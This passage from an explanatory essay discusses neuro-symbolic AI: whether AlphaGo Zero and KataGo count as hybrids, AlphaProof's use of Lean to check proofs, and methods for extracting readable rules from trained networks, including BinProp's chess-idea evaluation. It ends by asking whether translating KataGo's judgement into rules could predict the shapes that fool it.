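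That is a fair description of the program during a game, when the search decides which position to examine and calls the network to evaluate it. During self-play training, the roles are closer to the reverse, because the search is there to produce targets for the network. Without the search, the network fits another of Kautz's classes, in which the input and output are symbols but all the processing between them is neural. The same weights can therefore fall into different classes depending on how people use them.

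Calling AlphaGo Zero a "hybrid" also obscures how little Go expertise its symbolic part contains. That part consists only of the rules and a general method for comparing moves, which works equally well for chess. Reitman, Wilcox and the developers of GNU Go, by contrast, wanted to encode the expertise in symbols, including which groups are weak, which shapes connect and which moves are urgent. KataGo is a hybrid in a stronger sense than AlphaGo Zero, because its inputs include hand-coded results about ladders and safe areas.

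In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus argue that AI needs more than larger networks, and describe the combination of neural and symbolic methods as a "broad church". AlphaGo belongs in this category, but the category is so broad that AlphaGo's success is little evidence of whether a program would benefit from explicit knowledge of its subject, as the older symbolic tradition proposed.

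### Learned proposals and exact checks

In AlphaGo Zero, the network proposes moves and evaluates positions, and the exact rules keep the search on legal positions. MuZero's results suggest that restricting the search this way matters less than one might think, at least in board games. The rules matter more at the end of each self-play game, when they determine who won, because every value the network learns depends on those results. If another network had guessed the winners, its mistakes would have entered the training data, and nothing in the process would have corrected them.

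But you can't use the rules of Go to check a judgement made in the middle of a game. For example, KataGo breaks no rule when it lets a ring of its stones die.

Mathematical proofs can be checked more strictly. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in 2025, adapts AlphaZero's method to proofs written in Lean, a formal language. A network proposes the next step and a tree search explores the alternatives. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved.

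AlphaProof divides the work between a network and an exact program much as AlphaGo does, but a weakness in the network has different consequences. If AlphaProof's network has a weakness, the system may fail to find a proof, but Lean won't accept a false one. (People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.) A Go program has to move before anyone can check whether its judgement was right. The combination is therefore most reliable when the exact program can check the answer, which in Go is possible only once the game is nearly over.

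This is also the main reason to doubt that AI can do without symbolic systems. The Go programs show that a strong player doesn't need hand-written strategy, but they all still use exact procedures to search and to score games. In mathematics, an exact checker gives a guarantee that no learned judgement has given in Go.

### Turning learned patterns back into rules

If people can't write the patterns down from their own experience, they might be able to recover them from a trained network. This already works for very small problems. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) describes simulated creatures that look for grass, each controlled by a neural network. In one case, the researchers recorded a network's responses to random situations and had a transformer find a short formula that reproduced them. The formula amounts to moving towards the most grass,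 provided there is enough of it relative to the creature's age. It matched the network's choice in about 99% of 512 test situations.

Others aim for rules that people can edit as well as read. The method in *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) extracts rules from a trained network as a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules. It then tries changes to the program and keeps only those that improve its results in a separate evaluation. The edited rules can therefore be right in places where the network was wrong.

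A Go network is a much harder case than a creature that compares a few amounts of grass. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a survey of methods for taking networks apart, describes one of the main obstacles. Networks often store more features than they have units, so a single unit responds to several unrelated things. Translating each unit into a rule would then produce rules that make no sense on their own. Researchers first have to separate the features, then test whether changing them affects the network's behaviour as expected.

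Press and Golubev avoid this problem by not looking inside the engine. In their method, BinProp, a language model proposes a chess idea as a short Python function that returns true or false for any position. The program runs the function on 100,000 positions that are good for the player to move and 100,000 that are bad. For example, "The player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the good positions and 5.5% of the bad ones. BinProp keeps an idea if it is true more often in good positions than in bad ones, by more than one percentage point, and doesn't largely repeat an idea it already has. BinProp also combines a learned proposer with an exact test, but the test measures how well an idea predicts the evaluation, not whether it is the reason for it.

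BinProp explains a move by selecting the ideas that best separate positions reached after that move from positions reached after a weaker one. Press and Golubev tested the selected ideas on 24 new positions for each move. Eight followed the good move and kept its advantage, eight followed the weaker move, and eight were near misses, in which the player made the good move but went wrong later. An idea's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

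With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 proposing the ideas, the average score was 0.296, compared with 0.031 when the same model had to explain moves directly. The improvement is large, but the score is still below the average of about 0.35 that tossing a coin for each position would give. An idea that is true in all the near misses scores zero, however well it does elsewhere, so many of the ideas probably describe something real about the position without capturing what makes the move work.

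Fifteen titled chess players also compared explanations from the two methods and preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices. With the margin of error, the figure could be anywhere from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no preference. BinProp also finds useful ideas in Go, but Press and Golubev do not claim that any of these ideas reproduce an engine's reasoning.

Readable rules for Go would probably lose some accuracy, and small losses add up over a game. Suppose a set of rules gave the same move as KataGo's raw network 99% of the time. A player makes about 75 moves in a typical game, so if the differences were spread at random, the rules would give a different move at least once in 53% of games. Many of those moves would be harmless. But an opponent who could read the rules could look for positions where they fail, without first training an attacking program.

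Adding more rules for the exceptions would recover some of the accuracy but make the whole set harder to read. GNU Go's developers could read every one of their patterns and still struggled to predict how the patterns would work together. A complete translation of KataGo into rules might leave readers with the same difficulty and many more rules to keep track of.

A partial translation into symbolic rules could still be valuable. If researchers could translate just the part of KataGo that judges whether a large group is safe, even an approximate rule might show whether the program counts the same liberties twice around a ring. They could then predict which new shapes would fool it before an attacker finds them.
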